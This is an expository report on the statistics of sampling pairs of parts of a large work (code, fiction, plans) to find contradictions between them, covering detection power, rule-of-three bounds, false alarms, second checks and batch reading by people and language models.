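# Sampling Pairs to Find Flaws Between Parts of a Large Work: Quadratic Growth and Detection Power

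## What is a flaw between units, and what does a sampling audit promise?

Reviewers usually check a work too large to read in full by sampling. They examine some of its parts, chosen at random, and infer how sound the rest is. Auditors check invoices this way, and the arithmetic is well understood. The method assumes that a reviewer can recognize a bad part by examining it alone. But codebases, novels and plans also contain flaws between parts, where two parts contradict each other and neither is wrong by itself. To find such a flaw, a reviewer has to compare the right two parts, and a work of a thousand parts has about half a million pairs.

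### Three examples

In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that a ground program called SM_FORCES gave thruster data in pound-seconds, while the engineers who modelled the trajectory assumed it was in newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the model made each push too small by that factor, and the errors accumulated over the nine-month flight. Navigators later estimated that the orbiter had come within 57 kilometres of the planet, though it could not survive a pass below 80. Both units are legitimate, so a reviewer who read either piece of software without the other would have found nothing wrong.

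The case is a slightly imperfect example, because a reviewer could also have caught the mistake by checking SM_FORCES against the written interface specification, which required metric units. That check also takes two documents. NASA (2009) blamed a verification process that never confirmed that the navigation software met its requirements.

The story example comes from *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which collected contradictions from fiction written by large language models. A hospital receptionist opens a patient's file, which gives the name Michael Johnson, aged 45, but the patient's identification card gives the name Robert Wilson, also aged 45. Whether this is a flaw between parts depends on how the reviewer divides the story. The two sentences are close together, so a reviewer would see both at once when reading scene by scene, but not when reading sentence by sentence.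 Many contradictions span more text than this one. The average distance between a fact and its contradiction was 23.3% of the story's length for confusions over names, or about 2,100 words in a 9,000-word story, and 31.0% for contradictions of geography.

Suppose a hospital has a plan for moving to a new building. In step 212, an electrician cuts the power to the third floor for all of Saturday to replace a switchboard. In step 640, the pharmacy installs its vaccine freezers on the third floor on Friday. An electrician would approve step 212 and a pharmacist would approve step 640, but together the steps leave the freezers without power on Saturday, and the vaccines are warm by Sunday.

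### Terms

The *artifact* is the whole work under review, and the *units* are the n parts the reviewer divides it into, such as files, scenes or steps. A *relational flaw* is one that shows only when someone compares two or more specific units. The *witness* is the smallest set of units that together show the flaw, and the *witness size*, k, is the number of units in it. All three examples have k = 2. A mistake can have several witnesses. For example, SM_FORCES conflicts with both the trajectory model and the specification. For flaws of size two, the reviewer searches the N *candidate pairs*, of which r are *flawed pairs*.

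Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) give a similar formal definition for fiction in *Finding Flawed Fictions*. They treat a story as a set of statements that are true in its world, and a statement is a continuity error if the others together imply its negation. This definition leaves open how many of the other statements the contradiction needs, which witness size specifies. They built flawed stories by negating a fact from the first act in the later acts, then asked language models to identify both the erroneous sentences and the sentences they contradict. To filter out bad test cases, they gave a model the easier task of checking stories with the altered lines already marked. They note in a footnote that checking marked lines is much simpler than checking every possible combination of lines, but a reviewer of a finished work has no marked lines to check.

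The *budget*, b, is the number of checks the reviewer can make. Each check covers one unit in an ordinary audit and one pair in a search for relational flaws. *Recall*, σ, is the probability that a reader notices a flaw when its whole witness is in front of them. *Detection power* is the probability that the review finds at least one flaw when flaws exist.

Recall can be low. Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted inconsistencies and hired two professional web novelists to read every story in full. The novelists found 171 of the inconsistencies (17.1%). An automated checker, which extracts suspicious passages and compares them two at a time, found 550. A careful reader would probably find more than the novelists did, because the pay was a dollar a story and they finished all 200 in two days. Under the strict definition of recall, the reader also sees the contradicting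 passages side by side, which the novelists did not. But they knew they were looking for contradictions and had a list of the types to expect.

### The ordinary audit of single units

Suppose now that flaws sit inside units, as a wrong total sits inside an invoice. Of n units, d are bad. The reviewer draws b of them at random, never the same one twice, and for the moment recognises every bad unit on sight. The audit misses everything only if all b draws come from the n − d good units. Writing C(n, b) for the number of ways to choose b units out of n, the detection power is

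P(at least one bad unit) = 1 − C(n − d, b) / C(n, b).

The fraction is the chance of drawing no bad units under the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. When only one unit is bad, the formula simplifies to b/n. With n = 1,000 and b = 500, the chance of finding that unit is 50%, because the reviewer reads half the units. With two bad units, the chance of finding at least one rises to 75%, and with five it rises to 96.9%.

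Imperfect recall lowers all of these. A reader who notices four bad units in five has a 40% chance of catching a lone one, where a perfect reader has 50%. Size lowers them too. If the artifact grows to 10,000 units and the budget stays at 500, the chance of catching a lone bad unit drops to 5%: ten times the units, a tenth of the chance. (The fall is much steeper for a lone flawed pair.)

Professional auditors distinguish between these two ways of failing. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard, defines *sampling risk* as the risk that a conclusion from the sample differs from the one the auditor would have reached by examining everything. *Non-sampling risk* is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as failing to recognise an error in a document the auditor examined. In this report, sampling risk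 comes from a small budget and non-sampling risk from poor recall.

The American equivalent is *AS 2315*, issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies. It states that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. The PCAOB also holds that planning, supervision and proper conduct of the audit practice can make this non-sampling risk negligible. That may be true for invoices, but a score of 171 out of 1,000 is a reason to doubt it for contradictions in prose, even allowing for the hurry.

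Financial auditors also tend to ask whether misstatements add up to more than a tolerable sum, which is a less strict test than whether any flaw exists. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor draws 50 items out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects $60,000 for the whole. This method suits errors that are spread across many items. Where a single misstatement could be intolerable by itself, the PCAOB advises examining every such item instead of sampling. A reviewer can do the same for the riskiest files in a codebase, if someone can identify them.

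### What a clean sample allows one to conclude

Audits often find nothing, and medical statisticians have a rule for that case. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand examined what doctors can conclude when none of their patients has had a particular complication (*If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*). Under their *rule of three*, the risk is, with 95% confidence, at most three divided by the number of patients.

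Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, spelled out the derivation for surgeons. If the true rate of bad items is p, a single draw is good with probability 1 − p, and b independent draws are all good with probability (1 − p)^b. The largest p still compatible with a clean sample, at the 5% level, solves

(1 − p)^b = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/b) ≈ 3/b.

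The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Any rate above the bound would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for samples above 30, though even at 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, these results were compatible with a true rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

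For 500 clean units, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, which is six bad units in an artifact of 1,000. This bound is slightly too high because the rule assumes independent draws, but the reviewer has read half the units. Under the hypergeometric formula, a clean sample of 500 would occur 3.1% of the time if there were five bad units and 6.2% of the time if there were four. The audit therefore rules out five bad units at 95% confidence, but there could still be four, all among the 500 unread units.

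Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, object to using the rule as a forecast, with three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. The rule bounds the underlying rate, and the count in the next sample will vary around the number expected from that rate. A low rate also doesn't mean that every unit is good. If exactly one unit in the thousand is bad, half of all audits of this size will find nothing.

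So if the reader recognises a bad unit on sight, an ordinary audit can show that bad units are probably rare and put a number on how rare. This assurance is limited but quite useful.

### Why judging long AI-written work is a matter of pairs

That proviso fails for relational flaws. A reviewer who judges each unit in isolation will pass both halves of every contradiction, so the detection power is zero whether the reviewer checks 500 units or all 1,000. Real readers do better because they remember some of what they have read, but the web novelists' results show that memory is unreliable.

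The problem is most pressing for people who judge long work by AI systems, which produce text and code faster than people can read it. These judges have to assess the whole work from the small part they read. Li and colleagues asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and found that errors per story rose roughly in proportion to length. The best model they tested, GPT-5-Reasoning, averaged 0.09 detected errors per story, or about one error in every eleven stories. The true figure is probably higher, because the checker missed 45% of the planted errors. These models date from 2025, but *ConWriter* (2026), a paper on a method for keeping long stories consistent, still reports consistency drift as a common fault of strong commercial models. It also reports that some models made fewer errors per word in the longer of two story lengths, which departs from the trend Li and colleagues found.

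A low error rate is good news for readers and awkward for a judge who samples. An artifact with dozens of contradictions gives itself away fairly soon, while one with a single contradiction may not, and a single contradiction is enough to make "this codebase is consistent" false. That sentence is a claim about how files fit together. To verify it for flaws of size two, somebody would have to compare every file with every other. (If an opponent gets to pick where the flaw lies, as can happen in AI debate, where AI systems argue against each other before a judge, the odds change again.)

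To avoid a similar mistake in auditing, the PCAOB requires auditors to sample from a population that suits the question. Its example is an account that is too low because somebody left items out. Sampling the recorded items will never reveal the missing ones, so the auditor should sample from a source that would contain them, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. The PCAOB also says that when controls work only in combination, the auditor should treat the combination as a single procedure and evaluate failures on that basis. Applied to relational flaws, both rules imply that the reviewer should sample pairs.

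The population then becomes much larger. Each of the n units can pair with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is N = n(n − 1)/2. Ten units make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, a thousand make 499,500, and ten thousand make 49,995,000.

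## How fast does the chance of detection fall when pairs are drawn at random?

A reviewer who samples pairs can use the same arithmetic as in an ordinary audit, with pairs in place of units. The only difference is the size of the population, which is about 500 times larger for an artifact of 1,000 units.

### One flawed pair

Suppose exactly one of the N pairs contains a flaw and the reviewer draws b different pairs at random. Every pair has the same chance, b/N, of landing in the sample. The reviewer then has to notice the flaw, which happens with probability σ, so

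P(finding the flaw) = σb/N = 2σb / (n(n − 1)) ≈ 2σb/n².

If a work has 1,000 units and one flawed pair, a reader who checks 500 random pairs and never misses a flaw has a 500/499,500 chance of finding it, or one in 999. In the ordinary audit, 500 checks gave a 50% chance of catching a lone bad unit. The table shows how the chance of finding the pair changes with the size of the work, again assuming the reader never misses a flaw.

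| Units (n) | Pairs (N) | Chance of finding a lone flawed pair with 500 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 10.1% | 4,703 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.1% | 474,525 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 0.001% | 47,495,250 |

Multiplying the number of units by ten cuts the chance of detection to about a hundredth. The last column is 95% of all the pairs because, with a single flaw and no clue to where it is, the reviewer's chance of finding it equals the share of pairs checked. At a minute per pair, 500 checks take a little over eight hours. The 474,525 checks in the middle row would take one person about four working years, and those in the bottom row would take about 400.

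If recall is below 95%, checking every pair once can't give a 95% chance of detection. A reader who notices four flaws in five has only an 80% chance after one full pass. A second full pass would take another 499,500 checks and raise the chance to 96% if the two attempts were independent. The gain is smaller than that, because a reader who missed a flaw for lack of background knowledge will probably miss it again. For language models that check facts against each other, *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) also multiplies the number of pairs by the number of repetitions if the model's answers are noisy.

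### Several flawed pairs

If r pairs are flawed, the formula for bad units carries over, with N in place of n and r in place of d. With perfect recall, the detection power is

P(at least one flawed pair) = 1 − C(N − r, b) / C(N, b).

A simpler version is good enough for most purposes. The fraction is the chance that all r flawed pairs stay out of the sample. Each stays out with probability 1 − b/N, and when r and b are both small compared with N these events are nearly independent, so the fraction is about (1 − b/N)^r. That is close to exp(−rb/N), which gives

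P(at least one flawed pair) ≈ 1 − exp(−rb/N).

The reviewer can expect to draw rb/N flawed pairs. Power reaches 95% when this number is about three, which is the three in the rule of three. For a reader with imperfect recall, σb replaces b.

The approximation slightly underestimates the chance of detection when the sample is a large share of the pairs. With 100 units, ten flawed pairs and 500 checks, it gives 63.6%, while the exact formula gives 65.6%. With 1,000 units and 100 flawed pairs, the two agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

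Neither formula depends on how the r flawed pairs are arranged. They could come from r separate mistakes or from a single mistake that shows up in all r pairs. How quickly detection gets harder therefore depends on how r changes as the artifact grows.

### How the number of flawed pairs grows with the artifact

Suppose a novel has 1,000 scenes, all of which name the heroine. Her eyes are blue in one scene and brown in another, and no other scene mentions them. The novel has one flawed pair, and it would still have one if the author added 9,000 scenes that didn't mention her eyes. When r stays fixed like this, the budget needed for a given power grows as n².

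Suppose a character's name is spelled Catherine in one scene and Katherine in the other 999. The one scene contradicts each of the others, which makes 999 flawed pairs. A random sample of 500 pairs has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 1,500 has a 95% chance. When the number of flawed pairs, r, grows in proportion to the number of scenes, n, the number of checks needed for a given chance of detection also grows in proportion to n.

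If half the scenes use "Catherine" and half use "Katherine", there are 250,000 flawed pairs, just over half the total. Checking five random pairs would expose the problem 97% of the time. The same would be true of a novel ten times as long, because the number of checks needed stays constant when r grows as n². Even if only 1% of all pairs are flawed, about 300 checks give 95% power at any of the sizes in the table.

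A fixed number of random checks becomes less likely to find a flaw as an artifact grows, even if the number of flawed pairs grows in proportion to n. Suppose an artifact has one flawed pair for every ten units, so that r = n/10. The probability that 500 random checks detect at least one flawed pair is then 66% at 100 units, 9.5% at 1,000 and 1% at 10,000, even though the largest artifact has 1,000 flawed pairs. The probability falls because each tenfold increase in units multiplies the flawed pairs by ten but the total number of pairs by about a hundred. The number of checks needed for 95% power rises from about 1,280 to 14,700 and then 149,500.

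Some evidence suggests that ordinary contradictions grow in proportion to n. Li and colleagues found roughly proportional growth in stories written by language models. Database engineers see the same pattern when they merge two lists and look for pairs of records that describe the same person. In *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2017) considered two lists of n records each, in which every record has one counterpart in the other list. There are n − 1 wrong pairs for each right one, so a random search has to draw about n pairs for every match it finds. They write that finding the first match can take thousands of samples in practice, so they draw similar-looking pairs more often than the rest. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) also states that the number of matching pairs grows on the order of n.

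In Wikipedia, the share of facts that contradict another fact is far larger than the share of pairs that contradict each other. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English edition. A language model searched the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict each one, and human reviewers confirmed 23 of the facts it flagged, or 3.3% of the sample. Semnani and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because the search can miss contradictions, and extrapolate to between 37.6 and 121.9 million inconsistent facts. Those figures imply about 2.4 billion facts in all. If each inconsistent fact contradicts just one other, then roughly one pair in 70 billion is flawed. A reviewer comparing random pairs would have almost no chance of finding a contradiction. The study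 found 23 in a sample of 700 facts because it used a search engine to choose what to compare each fact with.

For serious flaws, a fixed r seems the safer assumption. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because of one mismatch between programs, and a larger code base would not have contained more copies of it. Repairs also keep r closer to fixed, since people tend to find and fix the widespread contradictions first.

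Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, built a test for language models with a fixed r. The model receives a collection of medical claims and has to list the contradictory pairs, of which there are always three, however large the collection. They classify tasks by how the number of small comparisons grows with the collection. The work of looking up a fact grows linearly, whereas finding all contradictions can mean comparing every pair, unless some structure in the collection lets the searcher skip some. They trained a small model separately on each of 22 tasks and lengthened the input from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On the 12 tasks whose work grows linearly, the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788. On ten tasks with faster growth, including the contradiction search, it fell from 0.851 to 0.511. This model had the whole collection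 in front of it, so the drop reflects failing recall and not unlucky sampling. (Whether reading many units together is still worthwhile is the subject of the next section.)

### What 500 clean pairs show

Suppose the reviewer checks 500 random pairs out of 499,500 and finds no flaws. By the rule of three, at most 0.6% of the pairs, or about 3,000, are flawed, with 95% confidence. The exact formula gives nearly the same limit, 2,980. In the ordinary audit, finding no flaws in 500 units meant that at most four units were bad, with the same confidence.

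An artifact with 3,000 flawed pairs would be in very poor condition. Each flawed pair involves two units, so the average unit would contradict six others. "At most 0.6% of pairs are flawed" is true of this artifact but sounds reassuring, mostly because people are used to rates per unit. A rate per pair has to be far smaller to indicate the same quality.

A clean sample of 500 pairs is a little evidence that the rate of flawed pairs is low, but almost no evidence that the artifact has no serious flaw. A single fatal contradiction among 499,500 pairs is a rate of 0.0002%, and the reviewer would need the 474,525 checks in the table to tell that rate from zero. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the artifact has one flawed pair or none. The sample will come back clean 99.9% of the time if there is a flaw and always if there is none, so a clean result should lower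 the reviewer's probability of a flaw from 50% to only 49.97%. In the ordinary audit, with one bad unit or none, a clean sample would lower it from 50% to 33%.

Which claim matters depends on how much damage a flaw does. A publisher who can tolerate a few slips in a long novel may care only about the rate. Spacecraft engineers want to know that no two programs disagree about units, so a bound of 3,000 is useless to them.

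*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) describes an automated search for privacy policies that contradict themselves, for example by promising not to sell personal data and then describing its disclosure to advertisers. Brackin left several categories of statement out of the search, partly because none of the 47 candidate pairs from those categories that reached the final check in a trial proved to be a contradiction. The 95% confidence interval for zero out of 47 runs from 0 to 7.5%. (The rule of three gives a lower limit of 6.4% because it doesn't divide the 5% chance of error between two ends.) In the categories that Brackin kept, about 11% of the candidates were confirmed. This suggests that the omitted categories yield fewer contradictions per candidate, but it doesn't show that they contain none, and Brackin doesn't claim that it does.

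### False alarms when a machine checks every pair

A machine could check all 499,500 pairs, which removes the sampling risk. But a checker sometimes reports a contradiction between two units that agree, a problem left out of the calculations so far. If this happens for one sound pair in a thousand, an exhaustive check produces about 500 false alarms. With one real flaw and perfect recall, the reviewer gets one real alarm among about 500 false ones and has no way of knowing which it is.

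Sampling fewer pairs doesn't improve these odds. A random sample of 500 pairs would yield, on average, half a false alarm and a thousandth of a real one, so an alarm is still about 500 times more likely to be false than real. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of pairs. With 10,000 units and still only one flaw, the same checker would raise about 50,000 false alarms if it checked every pair.

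A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is optimistic by published standards. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) describes a system that looks for contradictions between peer reviews of scientific papers. Before its later stages filtered the results, the system flagged 37% of the non-contradictions in one configuration and 51% in another. The second configuration, which was meant to miss fewer real contradictions, missed 11% of them, compared with 30% for the first. At a rate of 37%, an exhaustive check of the running example would raise over 180,000 false alarms. However, random pairs of units should be easier to dismiss than pairs of peer reviews, because the units in most pairs are unrelated.

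A checker's usefulness depends as much on how common the flaws are as on how often it errs. In the Wikipedia study, the system flagged 44 facts, 21 of which were not confirmed contradictions. Those 21 are about 3% of the 677 facts without a confirmed contradiction. About 3% of the facts were inconsistent too, so roughly half the flags were right, and an editor could reasonably look at all of them. At the same 3% false-alarm rate, the pairs in the running example would produce about 15,000 false alarms for one flaw.

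### What a second check adds

A second check of each alarm can remove most of the false ones. If the second reader also raises a false alarm on one sound pair in a thousand, and errs independently of the first, the expected number of false alarms falls from 500 to 0.5. The second round requires only about 500 comparisons, which would take a person about a day at one minute per comparison. On these assumptions, exhaustive checking by machine looks quite practical for 1,000 units.

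Brackin's search worked in stages like these, starting with 95,585 pairs of a promise and a practice from the policies of 123 companies, with both halves of each pair taken from the same policy. Filters based on category, wording and similarity reduced these to 3,965, and a small model trained to recognise contradictions flagged 704. Brackin then sent 293 pairs, nearly all from the flagged set, to a panel of three language models from different companies. The panel confirmed 32 by majority vote and dismissed the rest, about nine in ten. The run cost about $8. Independent experts haven't judged the 32, so nobody knows how many are real contradictions.

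A second check can also discard real flaws. If each reader recognises four flaws in five and the reviewer keeps only the pairs that both readers flag, the chance of keeping a lone flaw is 64%, again assuming the readers judge independently. Filters can discard real flaws too. When Brackin repeated the search with other models and sent the panel pairs that the similarity filter had excluded, the panel confirmed them at a comparable rate. The share of companies with at least one confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%.

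The weak point is the assumption that the two readers err independently. The number of false alarms that remain depends on how often the second reader errs on the pairs that fooled the first, and these are likely to be the confusing ones, such as a flashback that looks like a mistake in the timeline. If the second reader repeats one in ten of the first reader's 500 false alarms, 50 remain, and if it repeats half, 250 remain. Its average error rate over all pairs could still be one in a thousand in either case.

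Brackin warns that models from different companies may share errors, and the panel's verdicts include a possible example. Under the instructions, statements about different products don't contradict each other, but the panel still confirmed some pairs in which a promise about one product clashed with a general statement about the company's practices.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports the same tendency among confident answers from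 GPT-4.1 and Claude models, though from only 46 questions.

These percentages don't carry over directly to contradiction checking, where the answer is yes or no and two readers who are both wrong always agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers a more relevant result. It put legal questions to 15 models and took a majority vote, which was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. If the models had erred independently, fifteen reasonably good ones should have outvoted nearly all the mistakes.

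Using a different model for the second reading probably helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%. The other model may have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by that model alone. Song, whose paper is not peer reviewed, counted an error as found if either reviewer caught it. This measures how much a second reader improves recall, but a reviewer with 500 false alarms needs to know how well the second reader rejects them.

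The reviewer could have people check the alarms instead, but people also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. In *Misleading through Inconsistency*, Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025) asked trained annotators to label pairs of political statements as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. The annotators' agreement was about 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Politics is unusually contentious, and two engineers would more easily agree that pound-seconds and newton-seconds are different units. But in a plan or a novel, some of the 500 alarms will be neither clearly false nor clearly real.

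## Does it help to read many units together?

A reviewer who checks 50 separate pairs reads 100 units and makes 50 comparisons. A reviewer who read the same 100 units in one sitting and remembered them all could compare any two of them, which gives 4,950 pairs. Joint reading therefore covers 99 times as many pairs for the same amount of reading. But people and language models notice less as the amount of text grows, so the real gain depends on how quickly recall falls.

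### The chance that one batch holds both units

Suppose one pair is flawed and the reviewer draws a batch of s units at random. The first unit of the pair lands in the batch with probability s/n. If it does, s − 1 places remain for the other n − 1 units, so the second unit joins it with probability (s − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying the two gives

P(the batch contains the pair) = s(s − 1) / (n(n − 1)) ≈ (s/n)².

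With 1,000 units, a random batch of 100 has a 0.99% chance of including both units of a given pair. If the same 100 units are read as 50 separate pairs, the chance that the given pair is one of them is 0.01%.

The chance that a batch contains a given pair is roughly the square of the fraction of units read, which also works against the reviewer. A batch of half the units contains the pair only a quarter of the time, whereas an ordinary audit of half the units finds a lone bad unit half the time. For a 95% chance from a single batch, the reviewer must read 975 of the 1,000 units, because 0.975 squared is about 0.95, and that is almost as much work as reading them all.

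### Several batches at random

The budget of 500 pair checks used so far allows 1,000 unit readings, enough to read the whole work once. A perfect reader who uses them on separate pairs has one chance in 999 of finding a lone flaw. If the reader instead divides the work at random into ten batches of 100 and reads each batch together, the chance rises to 99/999, or 9.9%, because 99 of the other 999 units share a batch with the first unit of the flawed pair. Drawing each of the ten batches afresh from all 1,000 units lowers the chance slightly, to 9.5%, because some units are drawn more than once and others never.

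To reach 95% with fresh random batches, the reviewer needs 301 batches, which means 30,100 unit readings, or about 30 per unit. At half a minute per unit, which matches the earlier assumption of a minute per pair, this takes about six weeks, while reading pairs separately would take about four years.

Even when units are read together, the work still grows with the square of their number, so ten times the units means a hundred times the work. With 10,000 units, a random batch of 100 contains the flawed pair about once in 10,000 draws, and a 95% chance of drawing that pair requires about 30,000 batches. Batches would have to grow in proportion to the artifact to avoid this, but a reader's memory limits how large they can get.

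### Planning the batches so that every pair meets

Random batches waste effort by repeating pairs that earlier batches already covered. The reviewer can instead plan the batches so that every pair of units appears together at least once. Mathematicians call such a plan a *covering design*, and the Schönheim bound sets a minimum for the number of batches in it. Each unit has to meet 999 others, and it meets at most 99 in any one batch. Ten batches would give it only 990 meetings, so it has to appear in at least 11. A thousand units then need 11,000 places, and at 100 places per batch that makes at least 110 batches. In general the minimum is

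⌈(n/s) · ⌈(n − 1)/(s − 1)⌉⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The bound doesn't guarantee that 110 batches are enough. A simple plan that does work is to cut the artifact into 20 blocks of 50 units and read every pair of blocks together, which takes 190 batches.

A better plan is to sort the 1,000 units into 121 groups of eight or nine and place the groups on an 11-by-11 grid. Each row, each column and each diagonal that wraps around the edges of the grid becomes a batch, with diagonals taken at all ten possible slopes. That makes 12 directions with 11 lines in each, or 132 batches, none larger than 99 units. Because 11 is prime, any two cells lie on exactly one common line, so every pair of units shares at least one batch. The plan requires 12,000 unit readings, about two and a half weeks' work at the same pace, and a perfect reader is certain to find the flaw. With 132 random batches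 of 100, the chance would be 73%.

The grid mixes units from all over the work, which suits a list of requirements better than a novel. A reader given scenes 14, 207 and 655 can't follow the plot and will probably miss contradictions as a result. Consecutive scenes are easier to follow, but the scenes that need comparing are often far apart. In the stories that Li and colleagues studied, contradictions over names spanned almost a quarter of the text on average, and a batch that covers one consecutive tenth of a story can't contain two passages that far apart. The plan with 20 blocks is a reasonable compromise, since each batch consists of two continuous stretches of text.

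### Flaws that share a unit

When the reviewer draws separate pairs, only the number of flawed pairs matters, but with batches, their arrangement also matters a great deal.

Suppose the artifact has 100 flawed pairs. If no two of them share a unit, a random batch of 100 units contains at least one flawed pair 64% of the time. If all 100 pairs share one unit, as when a single scene contradicts 100 others, the chance drops to 10%, because the batch has to include that scene. A batch contains 0.99 flawed pairs on average in both cases, but in the second case 90% of batches contain none and the rest contain about ten each.

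The extreme example is the novel with one "Catherine" scene and 999 "Katherine" scenes. A batch of 100 scenes exposes the inconsistency 10% of the time, and 50 random pairs expose it 9.5% of the time. Reading the scenes together gains almost nothing here because the reviewer has to come across the one odd scene, as in an ordinary audit, before any comparison can help.

Dividing the whole work into batches solves this problem because no unit is left out. Suppose a single scene in a novel contradicts 100 others. Ten batches drawn independently will include that scene at least once 65% of the time, while ten batches that divide up the whole novel are certain to include it, almost certainly alongside some of the scenes it contradicts. Dividing up the work requires no extra reading, so there is little reason to draw batches any other way.

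### How far recall can fall before larger batches stop paying

All these figures assume that the reader notices any flaw in the batch. Write σ(s) for recall when the reader has s units to read together. A single batch then finds a lone flaw with probability σ(s) · s(s − 1)/(n(n − 1)). A reviewer who can afford R unit readings in total gets R/s batches. While the overall chance is small, it is roughly the sum over the batches:

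P(finding the flaw) ≈ R · (s − 1) · σ(s) / (n(n − 1)).

R and n are fixed, so the reviewer should choose the batch size that maximizes (s − 1)·σ(s). This product is nearly s·σ(s) for all but the smallest batches, so doubling the batch size increases it as long as recall falls by less than half.

The table applies this to an imaginary reader whose recall halves with every additional 100 units. The reader goes through all 1,000 units once, in batches of different sizes.

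| Units per batch | Batches | Chance that the flawed pair shares a batch | Recall | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9% | 93.3% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.9% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 5 | 19.9% | 25% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 2 | 49.9% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The best batch size for this reader is about 144 units, where recall is only 37%. A reviewer who keeps batches small enough to catch nearly every flaw in them is working inefficiently, at least when looking for a single flaw that could be anywhere.

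Reading many units together works better than reading separate pairs unless the reader's memory is very bad. A batch of 100 units covers 99 times as many pairs as the same amount of reading done two units at a time, so it is more likely to reveal a flaw if recall stays above about 1%. The two novelists who read Li and colleagues' stories caught 17.1% of the planted inconsistencies. A reader with the same recall on batches of 100 units would still be about 17 times as likely to find a lone flaw as a perfect reader of separate pairs.

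Low recall does more harm when the reviewer wants to be nearly sure of finding a flaw. If the reader notices half the flaws, one pass through the 132 planned batches finds a lone flaw only half the time. Repeating the plan until the chance reaches 95% takes about 580 batches, compared with 600 random ones, so planning loses most of its advantage. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, so the real numbers are probably higher, as with second checks of a single pair.

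### How recall falls for language models

Singhal and colleagues measured something close to σ(s) in the tests described earlier. They use the term *corpus task complexity* for how fast a task's work grows with the size of the collection. They measure that work by the number of questions put to an imagined oracle that can judge a few documents at a time. It is hard to prove which method needs the fewest questions, so they classify each task by the best method they can think of.

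Most of the 12 linear tasks in the CTC-Bench test suite are kinds of search. The ten faster-growing tasks include finding contradictions, matching questions to the documents that answer them, and putting shuffled passages back in order. For one task, the work grows with the cube of the collection's size, because the model has to find three passages whose counts of, say, nouns add up to a given total.

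For the contradiction task, Singhal and colleagues took single sentences from medical abstracts and had a language model write a conflicting claim for three of them. The shortest version, at about 2,000 tokens, typically has 56 claims and 1,540 pairs. The longest, at about 32,000 tokens, has 762 claims and about 290,000 pairs. The researchers plot a separate curve for this task but don't report its values, so we must rely on the average over the ten faster-growing tasks, which falls from 0.851 to 0.511.

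If recall fell in the same way, larger batches would still be worth using. Suppose a reader has 762 claims to check, two of which contradict each other. In batches of 56, the two share a batch 7% of the time, so a reader with 85% recall finds the contradiction about 6% of the time. A reader who checks all 762 claims at once finds it 51% of the time, even if recall drops to 51%. However, most of these scores are F1 scores, which differ from recall because they also penalise a model for reporting pairs that don't belong in the answer.

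The advantage reversed when the texts were longer than any the model had trained on. Singhal and colleagues retested ten of the tasks at 128,000 tokens, four times the longest training length. Scores on the five faster-growing tasks fell to between 4% and 14% of their values at 32,000 tokens. Making a batch four times as large helps only if recall stays above a quarter of its previous value, so a reviewer using this model would do better to read such a text in four parts.

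Another of their experiments comes close to comparing joint with separate reading. In a standard language model, a mechanism called attention relates the tokens of a text to one another, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. The experiment tested a variant that takes less computation because it processes each document by itself and lets only the question and the answer draw on all of them. On the linear tasks, the variant did about as well as full attention. On the faster-growing tasks, its average score was 27% lower at 2,000 tokens and 66% lower at 32,000. The documents were not fully separated, because three quarters of the model's layers used a different mechanism that carries information along the whole text, and the experiment did not change those layers. Reading documents in complete isolation may therefore lower scores further.

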